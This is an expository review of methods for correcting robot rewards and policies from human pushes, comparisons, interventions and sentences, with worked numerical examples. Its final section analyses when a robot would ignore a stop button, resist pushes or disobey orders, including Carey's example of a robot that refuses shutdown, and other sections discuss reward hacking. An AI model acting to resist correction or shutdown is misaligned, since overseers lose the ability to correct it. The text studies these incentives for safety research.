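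The researchers first gave the traces themselves, on a real arm with seven joints. Four traces were enough for simple features, such as height above the table or horizontal distance from a laptop, but more complicated features, such as avoiding the space between two objects, needed more traces. In three tasks where one feature was missing, they then compared the method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. Rewards built on the taught feature led to better paths and were closer to the intended reward, regardless of how much data each method had.

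Because of the pandemic, Bobu and colleagues ran their user study on a simulated arm that people dragged with a mouse. Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, gave ten traces for each of three features. The features they taught were far better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than those the researchers had taught. With p = 0.096 and so few people, that is weak evidence that the two were equally good. Rewards built on the participants' features still beat the network trained on demonstrations, even though experts had given those demonstrations on the real robot. However, experts also gave the pushes that set the weights in the participants' rewards.

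The researchers told participants which feature to teach. Someone who pushes a robot away from a vase presumably knows why, but other reasons are harder to express by moving the robot. The researchers mention comfort as a feature that people might not know how to teach. They also measured how well the robot learned a feature they knew was missing, so the results don't show how reliably a robot would notice a missing feature in ordinary use.

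*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to robots that start with no features. The person teaches every feature first, then demonstrates the task. This usually worked better than learning from demonstrations alone, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

Feature learning also depends on what the robot can sense. The researchers assumed the robot knew the positions of its joints and of the objects in the scene, and they gave the network these positions as input. If the vase is not among those objects, the robot can learn to avoid a region of the desk, but it will keep avoiding that region after the vase has moved. However, training on positions and orientations together was surprisingly difficult because some inputs happened to change together along the traces, so the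 researchers gave the network only one kind or the other. This choice is easier for someone who already knows what the feature is.

### Features that change together

In the vase example, the robot would probably never ask for a lesson. Pushing the cup straight away from the vase is also an efficient way to push it away from the laptop, so β̂ is high and the robot learns at nearly full speed.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, 12 people guided the arm while keeping a cup away from their own body, for which the robot had no feature. When they started from one position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every candidate goal. When they started from another, some people's paths also stayed well clear of the laptop, and from one of these the robot confidently inferred that the person cared about the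 laptop. Its confidence dropped when it used all 12 demonstrations, because other people had moved the cup past the laptop. More demonstrations like the misleading one would instead have strengthened the mistaken inference.

Suppose the robot does have a feature for the vase. A push away from both objects lowers both closeness values from 0.9 to 0.1, and the additive rule gives each a weight of −0.4. The weights (−0.8, 0) and (0, −0.8) would score every path the same way, as long as the two closeness values are always equal. The intended goal is among the candidates this time, but nothing that happens at this desk can distinguish it from the others. Corrections at a desk where the vase and the laptop stand apart would identify it, just as a more varied set of tasks helped to determine the weights on known features, but they could not do so for a robot without the vase feature.

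In FERRET, a system that Ngui and colleagues described in October 2026, the person can create such a desk by moving an object instead of waiting for one. The person edits the scene in extended reality while the robot's motion stays fixed. Only the moved object changes, so the edit can't have been about the robot's speed, posture or path length. As in feature learning, the system records the edit as a trace from more of the feature to less.

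They compared four neural networks for turning these traces into features. Their Relational model describes each object by its type, its attributes and its position relative to the gripper. It scores every object separately, then combines the scores with a smooth version of the maximum. Because it uses relative positions, moving the laptop to the left gives it the same input as moving the gripper to the right, so it can learn from either kind of trace. Two graph models learn the relations between objects from the data. The fourth network was the one from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*.

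In the most relevant test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. Every model learned to avoid the area around both objects when the traces came from moving the robot. When they came from moving the laptop, only the Relational model learned a feature close to the correct one. The graph models marked too wide an area as bad, and the older network could not connect the feature with the laptop.

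In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. The Relational model and both graph models could learn this, and the graph models did best on the closed cup, with almost no error. The older network had no information about the cup, so it treated both cases alike. A robot that can learn this kind of preference could stop taking the long detour when carrying an empty cup.

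Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves and did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether people would think to move the laptop instead of pushing the arm, or would move it in a way that taught the robot the right thing. They tested only the learning of features and left recovering the weights for future work. The designer also had to specify the objects' types and attributes by hand. This method would not make it easier for the robot to learn about a vase that it doesn't represent, since moving the vase would not change the robot's description of the scene.

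### Asking about weakly taught features

A robot may have every feature it needs and still have learned little about one of them, because people were attending to something else. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, from May 2026, looks for such features in a set of demonstrations. It gives each feature its own reliability parameter:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp[β₁θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + … + β_NΦ_N(ξ)θ_N]

If β for the laptop is close to zero, the demonstrations would look the same whatever the weight on the laptop feature was, so the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

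How much a feature varies across demonstrations suggests whether the person was controlling it. Suppose the cup's height is 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32 in three demonstrations, and its closeness to the laptop is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The variance is 0.0004 for height and 0.16 for closeness, so the person was probably controlling the height and not the closeness. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers simulated demonstrators who attended to different features to estimate the variance to expect in each case. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as distance from a fork, and the robot then picks the set of neglected features that best fits the variances it observed.

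The robot tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and the person gives more demonstrations with that feature in mind. When the robot relearns the weights, it relies mainly on the new demonstrations for the feature it named and on the old ones for the other features.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, then received up to five more. It recovered the intended reward better when it asked about the feature with suspicious variance than when it asked about random features. The advantage was smaller for some pairs of features, and the robot had little room to improve when the neglected feature was height above the table, because its paths were already good.

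Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed its current behaviour first, or named the feature it was unsure about. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned behaviour, as a fraction of the full range of rewards.

| What the robot did before asking | Separate weighting of old and new demonstrations | Change in reward |
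|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | No | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | No | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | No | −0.017 |
| Named the feature | Yes | +0.021 |

Naming the feature helped only when combined with the weighting. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. They argue that the weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to attend to. That is reasonable, but the result makes the effect of the explanation itself less certain. The explanation did change people's behaviour. Most who received it said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas those who watched the robot often misjudged which feature was the problem.

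People did not find the task significantly less work when the robot named the feature. Five participants preferred this, five preferred seeing the robot's behaviour, and two preferred no guidance. The robot always named the right feature by design, so the study doesn't test whether the variance method can find neglected features in real people's demonstrations.

All of this work used complete demonstrations, and the variance test probably wouldn't work unchanged for pushes. A demonstrator controls the whole path, but someone who pushes the arm leaves most of the robot's plan as it was. If the robot always plans to pass the laptop at the same distance and nobody touches that part of the path, the closeness values will hardly vary. Under the test, this would suggest that people had taught the feature carefully, when they might never have thought about it. For pushes, the covariance matrix in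 Losey and O'Malley's filter is a better guide because it directly records which weights remain uncertain after the corrections.

The question itself should carry over to corrections more easily. If the robot says it is unsure about the laptop and the person then pushes the arm, the robot can reasonably attribute the push to the laptop weight instead of guessing from whichever feature changed most. Showing the planned path at the same time might also help. One participant who preferred to see the robot's behaviour said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory", which nearly describes a correction.

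The method can ask only about features the robot already has, so it could never ask about the vase, but it could ask about the laptop. If the person had pushed the cup away from the laptop several times and then replied that the laptop doesn't matter, the robot would have good evidence that it lacked a feature, and could ask for a feature trace.

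## Applying corrections to a written reward or a trained policy

A robot that learns from corrections usually starts with a written reward or a trained policy. The additive rule can start from an engineer's written reward, but it uses the same step size for every weight, whether the engineer thought carefully about a feature or never considered it. Many newer robots run on a trained policy and have no written weights, so a correction has to change their actions some other way.

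### A written reward as evidence

Engineers usually write a reward with particular settings in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat that reward as evidence about the intended goal in those settings only. In their example, an engineer expects a mobile robot to encounter only grass and dirt, so her reward doesn't mention lava. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour everywhere she tested the robot, so the robot should not treat the omission as evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

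Like a push, a written reward needs an observation model. Write θ̃ for the written weights and Φ̃ for the average feature totals of the paths that a robot would take under θ̃ in the designer's own setting. The probability that a designer with the intended weights θ* would write θ̃ is

P(θ̃ | θ*) ∝ exp(β θ* · Φ̃)

Designers are likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the settings they have in mind, and β measures how reliably they do so. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate goal. The exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one approximation, the robot calculates the probabilities as if it had received β demonstrations with the feature totals Φ̃.

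Suppose the engineer wrote the weights (−0.5, 0, −1) for height, closeness to the laptop and length while testing on a desk without a laptop. Closeness was zero for every path, so the laptop weight has no effect on θ* · Φ̃. The engineer's zero therefore leaves every laptop weight as probable as it was before.

Somebody then puts a laptop on the desk. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to laptop weights of −1, 0 and +1. It includes +1 because some people might want their coffee within reach as they type.

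| Path | Score if the laptop weight is −1 | If it is 0 | If it is +1 | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| B | −1.35 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −1.35 |
| C | −0.85 | −0.75 | −0.65 | −0.85 |

The average reward weight on the laptop is zero, so a robot that maximised its expected reward would take path B, as if it were certain of that weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case, so it takes path C.

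Worst-case planning depends on which value of each feature counts as zero. If the engineer measured closeness relative to path B, B would have a closeness of 0 and C would have −0.8. The paths would rank the same under any given set of weights, but C's worst score would fall to −1.55 while B's would be −0.45, so the robot would take B. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, the best zero point was the average feature values from the designer's setting. At the desk, that means measuring from a closeness of zero, so the robot takes C.

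In small simulated grids, a robot using the method avoided lava much more often than one that followed the written reward literally. In another test, two sensors agreed in the designer's setting but disagreed later, and the robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. The robot could also avoid lava without a lava feature, using 50 raw sensor readings. Avoiding lava was harder when a classifier first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

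The researchers supplied the written rewards themselves instead of using human designers. The model assumes that a reward works well in the setting it was written for, but in Booth and colleagues' experiment 17% of submitted rewards failed even in the easiest layouts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot's caution would also make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as lava, and they suggest that it should ask the designer questions.

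A designer can also provide more evidence of the intended goal by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats all of these rewards as observations of one goal, which made the designers' job easier and improved performance. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidate goals can differ from the rewards a designer could have written, so a simple written reward can be evidence for a more complicated goal.

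Inverse reward design could also supply the starting uncertainties for Losey and O'Malley's filter. Because the engineer never considered the laptop, the robot at the desk would start with fairly low uncertainty about the weight on height but very high uncertainty about the weight on the laptop. A push that changed both features would then mostly change the robot's estimate of the laptop weight.

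### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, changes the written reward itself. It adds a correction term, g:

repaired reward(s, a, s′) = r̂(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here s is a state, a is the action taken there, s′ is the next state and r̂ is the written reward. A suitable g could turn any written reward into the intended one. Learning g may be easier than learning a whole reward because the written one is already right about most situations.

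The method starts with g at zero and repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Run that policy, and also run a fixed reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask a person which trajectory is better in pairs that contain one from each policy.
4. Train g again on all the comparisons so far.

These comparisons are rankings of finished trajectories. The person never touches the robot or shows it a better path.

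A neural network could fit the comparisons in many ways, so the researchers designed a loss with three parts:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

L_pref is the usual loss for learning from comparisons, and it falls as the repaired reward predicts the person's choices better. L⁺ covers pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly and penalises the squared correction on both trajectories, so g tends to leave their scores unchanged. L⁻ covers pairs that the written reward ranked wrongly and penalises changes only to the trajectory the person preferred, which encourages g to lower the score of the worse trajectory instead of raising the score of the better one. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so the penalties weaken as those pairs accumulate.

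Scores are lowered because reward hacking usually happens when the reward scores something too high. Suppose a robot can put a cup on one of four shelves, and the reference policy always uses shelf Y.

| Shelf | Written reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 3 | 5 |

The robot starts with shelf W, and the person prefers Y. If g lowers W below 2, the robot next tries Z, the best shelf, so one comparison is enough. If g raises Y above 4, the robot uses Y from then on. Both policies then do the same thing, and the person never compares Z with anything.

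The method can also stop too early. If the person valued shelf X at 9, the robot would still move from W to Z. The person would prefer Z to Y, as the repaired reward already predicts, so they would have nothing to correct and the robot would never try X. Someone giving a physical correction could move the cup to X.

### What the theorems cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound for a version of the method that explores more. In this version, the robot checks whether comparing its policy with the reference would be informative enough. If not, it takes the policies that could still be optimal and compares the two whose difference in features is most uncertain. The proof assumes that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose between trajectories according to the Boltzmann model.

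If the robot also knows how its actions change the world, total regret over T rounds grows no faster than C₁d√T, ignoring other constants and logarithmic factors. C₁, which is at least 1, limits how much less informative the comparison with the reference can be than the best available comparison. Average regret therefore shrinks at the same rate as in coactive learning. The bound is C₁ times that of an earlier method with no written reward, and it doesn't improve when the written reward is good. It shows that starting with a written reward does little harm in the long run, but the evidence that it helps comes from the experiments.

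The experiments used a simpler version without the extra exploration, so the regret bound doesn't apply. By a separate theorem, if this version's policy stays the same from one round to the next, it performs at least as well as the reference policy under the intended reward. The proof uses the last round of comparisons, where the repaired reward agrees with the person on every pair and ranks nothing above the trajectories of its own best policy. The person therefore can't have preferred any of the reference policy's trajectories.

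The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing, and it allows the robot to settle on shelf Z when X is better. It also assumes that people judge each trajectory by its regret and never make mistakes, whereas the simulated people in the experiments chose randomly under the Boltzmann model, based on total reward.

### Four tests of reward repair

The researchers used four simulated tasks in which policies trained on the written reward do badly.

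| Task | Fault in the written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment before health | 1,521 |
| Merging onto a highway | Favours average speed, so cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | Treats tomatoes as watered when the robot is at the sprinkler | 361 |

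They compared reward repair with methods that learned a whole reward from comparisons, methods that learned a correction term in other ways, and a policy trained on the written reward but kept close to the reference. After two updates, reward repair did much better than every alternative in three of the four tasks. In the highway task, it matched the best method that learned from scratch. Its final performance was at least as good as every other method's in all four tasks, and it outperformed its reference policy in each.

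The main results average only three runs per method. The researchers later ran the five methods that learn from comparisons six more times, mostly for fewer rounds. In every task except the highway one, reward repair was significantly better than each of the others at some point. None of the others was significantly better than reward repair once the comparisons had begun.

The tomato task suggests why the other methods struggled. After 1,800 comparisons, one method that learned from scratch rewarded the robot whenever it was on a tomato square, not just when it watered a tomato for the first time. Again, a means was rewarded as if it were the end, so the robot stayed at one tomato. Without L⁺ and L⁻ in reward repair, the robot learned to overvalue whatever the reference policy did.

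A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a better one, apparently because the robot needs a contrast with its own behaviour more than an example to follow. But the written reward does have to contain some information, since the method didn't reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task when it started from a random reward.

A program supplied all the preferences, using the intended reward. In the tomato task, performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise in these preferences, so that a comparison that had been right 90% of the time was right only 75% of the time. A person supplying the preferences would have to watch only 38 trajectories in a round, 19 from each policy, but would have to make 361 comparisons, because each trajectory from one policy is paired with every trajectory from the other.

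When the researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair, performance held up or improved in the highway and pandemic tasks but eventually declined in the insulin task. They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. A repaired reward may therefore be reliable only up to the amount of optimisation it has been tested with. Similarly, the written highway reward failed when Pan and colleagues used larger networks.

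### Residual rewards for robot arms

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) also adds a learned correction to an existing reward, but without a reference policy or the two extra penalties. The existing reward can come from an engineer, a language model or demonstrations. People, or a program in their place, compare short segments of the robot's behaviour. The correction network takes the existing reward's value as an input, and its output is limited to between −1 and 1.

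This has the same justification as the additive rule, with the existing reward as the starting guess. The additive rule changes only a few weights, whereas the network can change the reward for any combination of state and action.

In simulated arm tasks, training on the existing reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while adding the correction raised success to 100%. This worked even when the engineer's reward measured only the distance from the hand to the object. The existing reward also made the method less sensitive to wrong comparisons. When 10% of the comparisons in a button-pressing task were wrong, a standard method that learned from scratch succeeded 16% of the time. The residual method succeeded 98.8% of the time with an engineer's reward and 46.5% with one learned from demonstrations. With 15% wrong, none of the versions reached 50%.

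Cao and colleagues also had five volunteers make a total of 400 comparisons for a window-opening task. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with the standard method. However, the interface displayed the total reward of each segment, which the volunteers could use in addition to their own judgement.

A real arm then ran policies trained in simulation with simulated preferences. After 800,000 training steps, the residual method picked up a block and carried it to a target in 95% of attempts, while the standard method never succeeded. In an easier pushing task, the success rates were closer, at 95% and 90%.

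Yet Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that a version of this method did poorly on their tasks. In the tomato grid, the faulty reward sent the robot to the sprinkler. The robot compared only its own attempts, so it learned to value the few tomatoes on the way and never explored the others. The researchers suspect that Cao and colleagues' rewards worked better because those rewards at least led the robot towards its task. That can't be the full explanation, because Cao and colleagues' method also reached 100% success in the button-pressing task when the engineer's reward was reversed. The two groups also trained their policies with different algorithms. Still, an engineer who suspects that a reward sends the robot somewhere useless should probably compare the robot's behaviour with something other than its own attempts.

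### Teaching a policy through interventions

A trained policy may have no written reward to repair. The most direct way to correct the policy is for a person to take control when the robot is about to fail. The system records what the robot sensed and what the person did, then trains the policy to take the person's actions in those situations. The recordings show how to recover from the robot's own mistakes, and expert demonstrations may never include such recoveries.

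In *AutoIntervene* (2026), two rounds of targeted interventions improved policies on seven tasks more than additional full demonstrations did. If the operator keeps control after the recovery, the policy also trains on situations it could already handle, which dilutes the correction. A system that returned control automatically did better on average than one in which the operator chose when to stop, and it used about 74% less additional recorded data than the full demonstrations.

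*Q-OIL* (2026) describes two other methods that learn from interventions: HG-DAgger, which trains the policy to copy the person's actions, and SIRIUS, which also trains on the robot's own actions and gives some examples more weight. HIL adds interventions to the experience used for reinforcement learning. RLIF gives a negative reward to the states just before an intervention. Of these methods, RLIF comes closest to treating an intervention as evidence about the goal, but where its penalty falls depends on when people step in. In Wang and colleagues' block experiment, many people waited until the robot had almost finished, so the penalty could fall on the wrong part of the motion.

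Imitation also tends to limit the robot to what the person showed it. *OHP-RL* (2026) gives this as a reason for combining interventions with reinforcement learning, which lets the robot improve beyond those interventions. But reinforcement learning needs a reward, so someone must still specify one.

The reward can be very simple for some skills. In *Value as Memory*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model to fold laundry, assemble a box and put together a magnetic toy bus. The robot received a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise. It started with demonstrations, then practised while people intervened, and finally practised without new interventions. The system treated each intervention as the end of a failed attempt, so it learned to expect poor results from the behaviour that led to it.

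Success rates averaged 29.4 percentage points higher when the policy could use its own recent estimates of progress, and 32.8 points higher with online training than with a matched offline method. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the human interventions, but the robot did learn to fold laundry without anyone first having to describe a well-folded garment as a list of features.

### Corrections in words

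A sentence can change either a planner's cost or a policy's actions. Sharma and colleagues change the cost. Their neural network turns an image of the scene and a sentence into a map of costs for different positions and speeds. The planner adds this map to its existing costs and plans again.

The system distinguishes constraints from temporary targets. A constraint such as "stay away from the bottle" remains in force alongside earlier ones. If the sentence names a place to go, the system switches off the original task cost until the robot gets there. A person can therefore guide a stuck arm around an obstacle without changing its final goal. Provided the network classifies the sentence correctly, this avoids the mistake of the robot that learned to value hovering above the coaster.

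When the sentence was the planner's only information about what to do, the method succeeded on 95% of instructions to stay away from an object but only 45% of instructions to go to the object's left. On a real arm, it followed 17 of 20 sentences with unfamiliar wording but handled only 4 of 10 unfamiliar objects. When the scene contained two identical objects, it produced paths to both.

A frozen policy has no planning objective for a correction to change. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Can One Sentence Fix?* that changing the policy's instruction can only bring out behaviour it could already produce. Their system instead uses a sentence to adjust the robot's actions directly. A language model turns "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a direction, a rough size and a time window. The system adds the resulting movement to the policy's output during that window,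 and the policy handles the rest of the task.

To find out which failures this could fix, they tested two vision-language-action models on simulated tasks with new instructions. In 22–23% of the instructions that led to failures, the robot reached the right target but moved too far, not far enough, or with the wrong force. In the others, the robot mostly misunderstood the instruction or chose the wrong object, which a small adjustment can't fix. When asked for the middle bowl, for instance, a robot took the one in the middle of the camera image instead of the one in the middle of the row.

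After the researchers moved the base of a real robot, one sentence of correction per series of ten trials raised its success from 10 of 30 trials to 30 of 30 in each of two conditions with familiar objects. With a new object, success rose from 2 of 30 to 24 of 30. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials with and without correction, because the robot never got past the first step.

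A fixed adjustment can also disrupt attempts that would have succeeded. In a simulated microwave task, it corrected 5 of 9 failures but caused 8 of 41 successful attempts to fail. Kwon and colleagues wrote the corrections themselves, so it is uncertain how well other people would judge the size and timing. The robot also learns nothing from the sentence, as they acknowledge, so somebody has to write a new one if its base moves again.

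### Letting a reward choose the correction

People may be better at noticing when a robot needs help than at showing it exactly what to do. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, October 2026) tests a method that uses human corrections to decide when and in which directions a robot should adjust its motion, but learns the adjustment itself from a task reward.

Their humanoid robot used a frozen policy for each of three tasks: stacking trays, putting a marker into a narrow groove and stacking cups. A person watched 8–10 attempts per task and nudged the arm with a handheld controller when necessary. The nudge was added to the policy's action instead of replacing it. The corrected policy has a similar form:

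a = a_B + g B_H z

The frozen policy supplies a_B. The gate g is 1 when the robot should make an adjustment and 0 otherwise. The columns of B_H are the directions of adjustment that people used, and z sets how far to move in each.

The gate learns from the five moments before each human correction. It needs these earlier moments because during a correction the person has already changed the robot's situation. On ten new attempts without human help, a gate trained on moments during corrections never switched on, while the gate trained on the moments before them switched on every time. However, in a held-out test on the marker task, it detected the start of only 17 of 36 corrections.

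The arm has seven joints, but people's nudges moved them in a few consistent combinations. Three directions captured 97.3% of the squared size of the corrections in the tray task, and two captured at least 96% in each of the other tasks. The robot explored only in these directions and only while the gate was on. Reinforcement learning then used the task reward to choose z over two rounds of practice.

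The direct-imitation method in the table was trained to reproduce the same human corrections and used the same gate. Each figure is the number of successes in 12 trials.

| Task | Frozen policy alone | Direct imitation of corrections | Corrections plus task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Imitation made the robot worse at stacking trays. A nudge that helped in one situation may have been too large or badly aimed in another. The combined method did best on every task, although with only 12 trials, the difference between 5 and 7 successes with the marker is weak evidence.

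The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the reward, because the imitation method could adjust all seven joints freely, while the combined method was limited to two or three directions and also had extra practice. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another imitator restricted to the same directions. On the same recorded situations, its typical adjustment was 3.7 times as large as the combined method's. This shows that the two learned different corrections, but Singh and colleagues don't report how often the restricted imitator completed the tasks. They also warn that the gate may depend on the habits of the person who gave the corrections.

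### Correcting the objective or the skill

If corrections update an explicit objective, people can check what the robot has learned. After two pushes at the desk, an engineer can read that the laptop weight is −0.4, ask the person whether a longer detour would be worthwhile, and change the number. A planner can use the same weights at another desk, though the robot may need more corrections there. A policy that has copied the two pushes may instead have learned to move the cup down and to one side. It has millions of network parameters, so trying it may be the only practical way to find out what it will do at another desk.

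An explicit reward can be hard to inspect. The correction term in reward repair is a neural network, so nobody can read it as a list of trade-offs. It can still score trajectories that the robot hasn't followed, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could use their repaired rewards to train new policies. Mehta and Losey also use a neural network, but they start without a written reward or preset features. Their network learns to score a person's corrected motion above slightly altered versions of it, and an optimiser then uses those scores to plan a path. The robot doesn't need to practise by trial and error, but the learned reward is no easier to read.

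Correcting the policy is more practical when the skill itself is difficult. A person can stop a shirt from bunching up without being able to describe the right fabric tension. A robot with the correct objective might still be unable to plan that motion, because it would have to predict how the fabric will move. The laundry and marker experiments are good evidence for this approach, while much of the evidence for learning explicit weights comes from tasks with only a few features, such as carrying cups.

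But the rewards that train these skills can leave out what the person wants. A reward given only for a finished stack of trays doesn't discourage the robot from passing them over somebody's laptop. The person could correct the policy each time. Alternatively, the robot could keep a few explicit weights for preferences such as distance from people and fragile objects, and use them to choose among the motions its policy can produce. A nudge to line up a tray would then train the skill, while a push away from the laptop would change the weights. The robot would have to tell the two apart, which is difficult because both may reach it as a force on the same joint.

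## Whether the robot goes on accepting corrections

A correction can add to the running estimate only if the robot doesn't prevent it. The robot arms described so far don't resist corrections, because their impedance controllers yield to a push whatever the weights are and their planners don't account for future pushes. A robot that predicted people's interventions could calculate a higher expected reward for stiffening its joints, staying out of reach or ignoring a stop button. Most of the theory concerns the stop button, the simplest kind of correction.

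### The off-switch argument

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the choice as a short game. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The argument for waiting has these premises:

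1. The robot's only aim is to maximise the person's reward.
2. The robot doesn't know U, and thinks the action could be either good or bad.
3. The person knows whether U is positive or negative, and stops the robot only when it is negative.
4. Waiting costs nothing.
5. The person's decision is the robot's only further source of information about U.

Waiting therefore lets every good action through and blocks every bad one. Compared with the better of the other two options, the robot gains

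Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The first term is the advantage over switching itself off, and the second is the advantage over acting at once. Both are positive as long as the robot is unsure whether the action is good.

Suppose a new route for the cup is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting for a person who never errs is worth 6. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability p, they block some good routes and allow some bad ones, so waiting is worth

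0.6 × 10(1 − p) − 0.4 × 10p = 6 − 10p

Waiting is better than acting if p is below 0.4. If the person decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to ignore them.

The comparison changes as past corrections make the robot more confident that its choice of route is good.

| Robot's confidence | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting wins if p is below |
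|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10p | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 − 10p | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10p | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10p | 0.01 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer to the person only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. This reason to defer therefore weakens as learning improves the robot's estimate.

The robot can lose its reason to ask after a single approval. Suppose the person errs 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, and approves the route once. The robot's confidence rises from 0.6 to about 0.86. It then has no reason to ask again, because a refusal would only return its confidence to 0.6, and acting would still be worth 2.

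The robot's incentive to wait lasts longer when the stakes are higher. If a bad route would mean a loss of 100 because the coffee would ruin the laptop, a robot with a confidence of 0.95 should still wait for anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time. This holds only if the robot's model includes the possibility of a loss that large.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive the incentive for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

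Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions depend strongly on U. The second is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it just as often but at random. As σ² shrinks, the second term outweighs the first unless the person makes no mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

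A robot that is certain of U should wait for a person's decision only if that person never errs. A robot would behave as if it were this certain if it used the additive rule's single estimate to decide whether to accept a push.

### Following orders or acting on inferred preferences

A robot can do better by deferring less. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that carries out every order with one that estimates the person's weights from all the orders so far and does what is best under that estimate. The person knows the right weights but sometimes gives a poor order.

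They prove that the best possible robot is of the second kind. On average, it does at least as well as the obedient robot in every round, and it obeys every order only if the person never errs. Because it combines many orders, one careless order has little effect after many better ones. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are actually best. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots eventually gained more from using their own estimates when the person was less reliable, but they also took longer to learn.

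These proofs assume the robot has the right features. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have and sometimes did worse than if they had followed orders. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more, but eventually still gained as much from using their own estimates.

The vase example shows why a missing feature has this effect. Suppose the vase stands on a desk without a laptop, and the person orders the robot to take a detour of length 0.6 instead of the short route of length 0.3. In the robot's features, the two routes differ only in length. With the length weight fixed at −1, the detour scores 0.3 lower under every candidate goal, so no number of orders will make the robot take it. If the robot had a vase feature, and the detour lowered closeness to the vase from 0.9 to 0.1, the detour would score higher than the short route under any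 vase weight below −0.375.

Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few. They also favour maximum likelihood estimation, which uses no prior and picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable. A robot using this method follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. If its observation model has the wrong value for the person's reliability, its actions do not change, because the error rescales all the weights equally.

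### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an error in the robot's prior or reward model can remove deference altogether, even if the robot is still uncertain. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example, continuing is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. Shutting down is worth 0. In one robot in ten, a programmer's sign error has turned the formula into 2 + 52θ. If θ is 1 and the person orders a shutdown, a correct robot infers that continuing is worth −50 and stops. A faulty robot calculates that continuing is worth 2 or 54, so nothing it could learn about θ would make it stop. The robot is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of cases, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value for the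 person. The person can never gain more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever orders they give.

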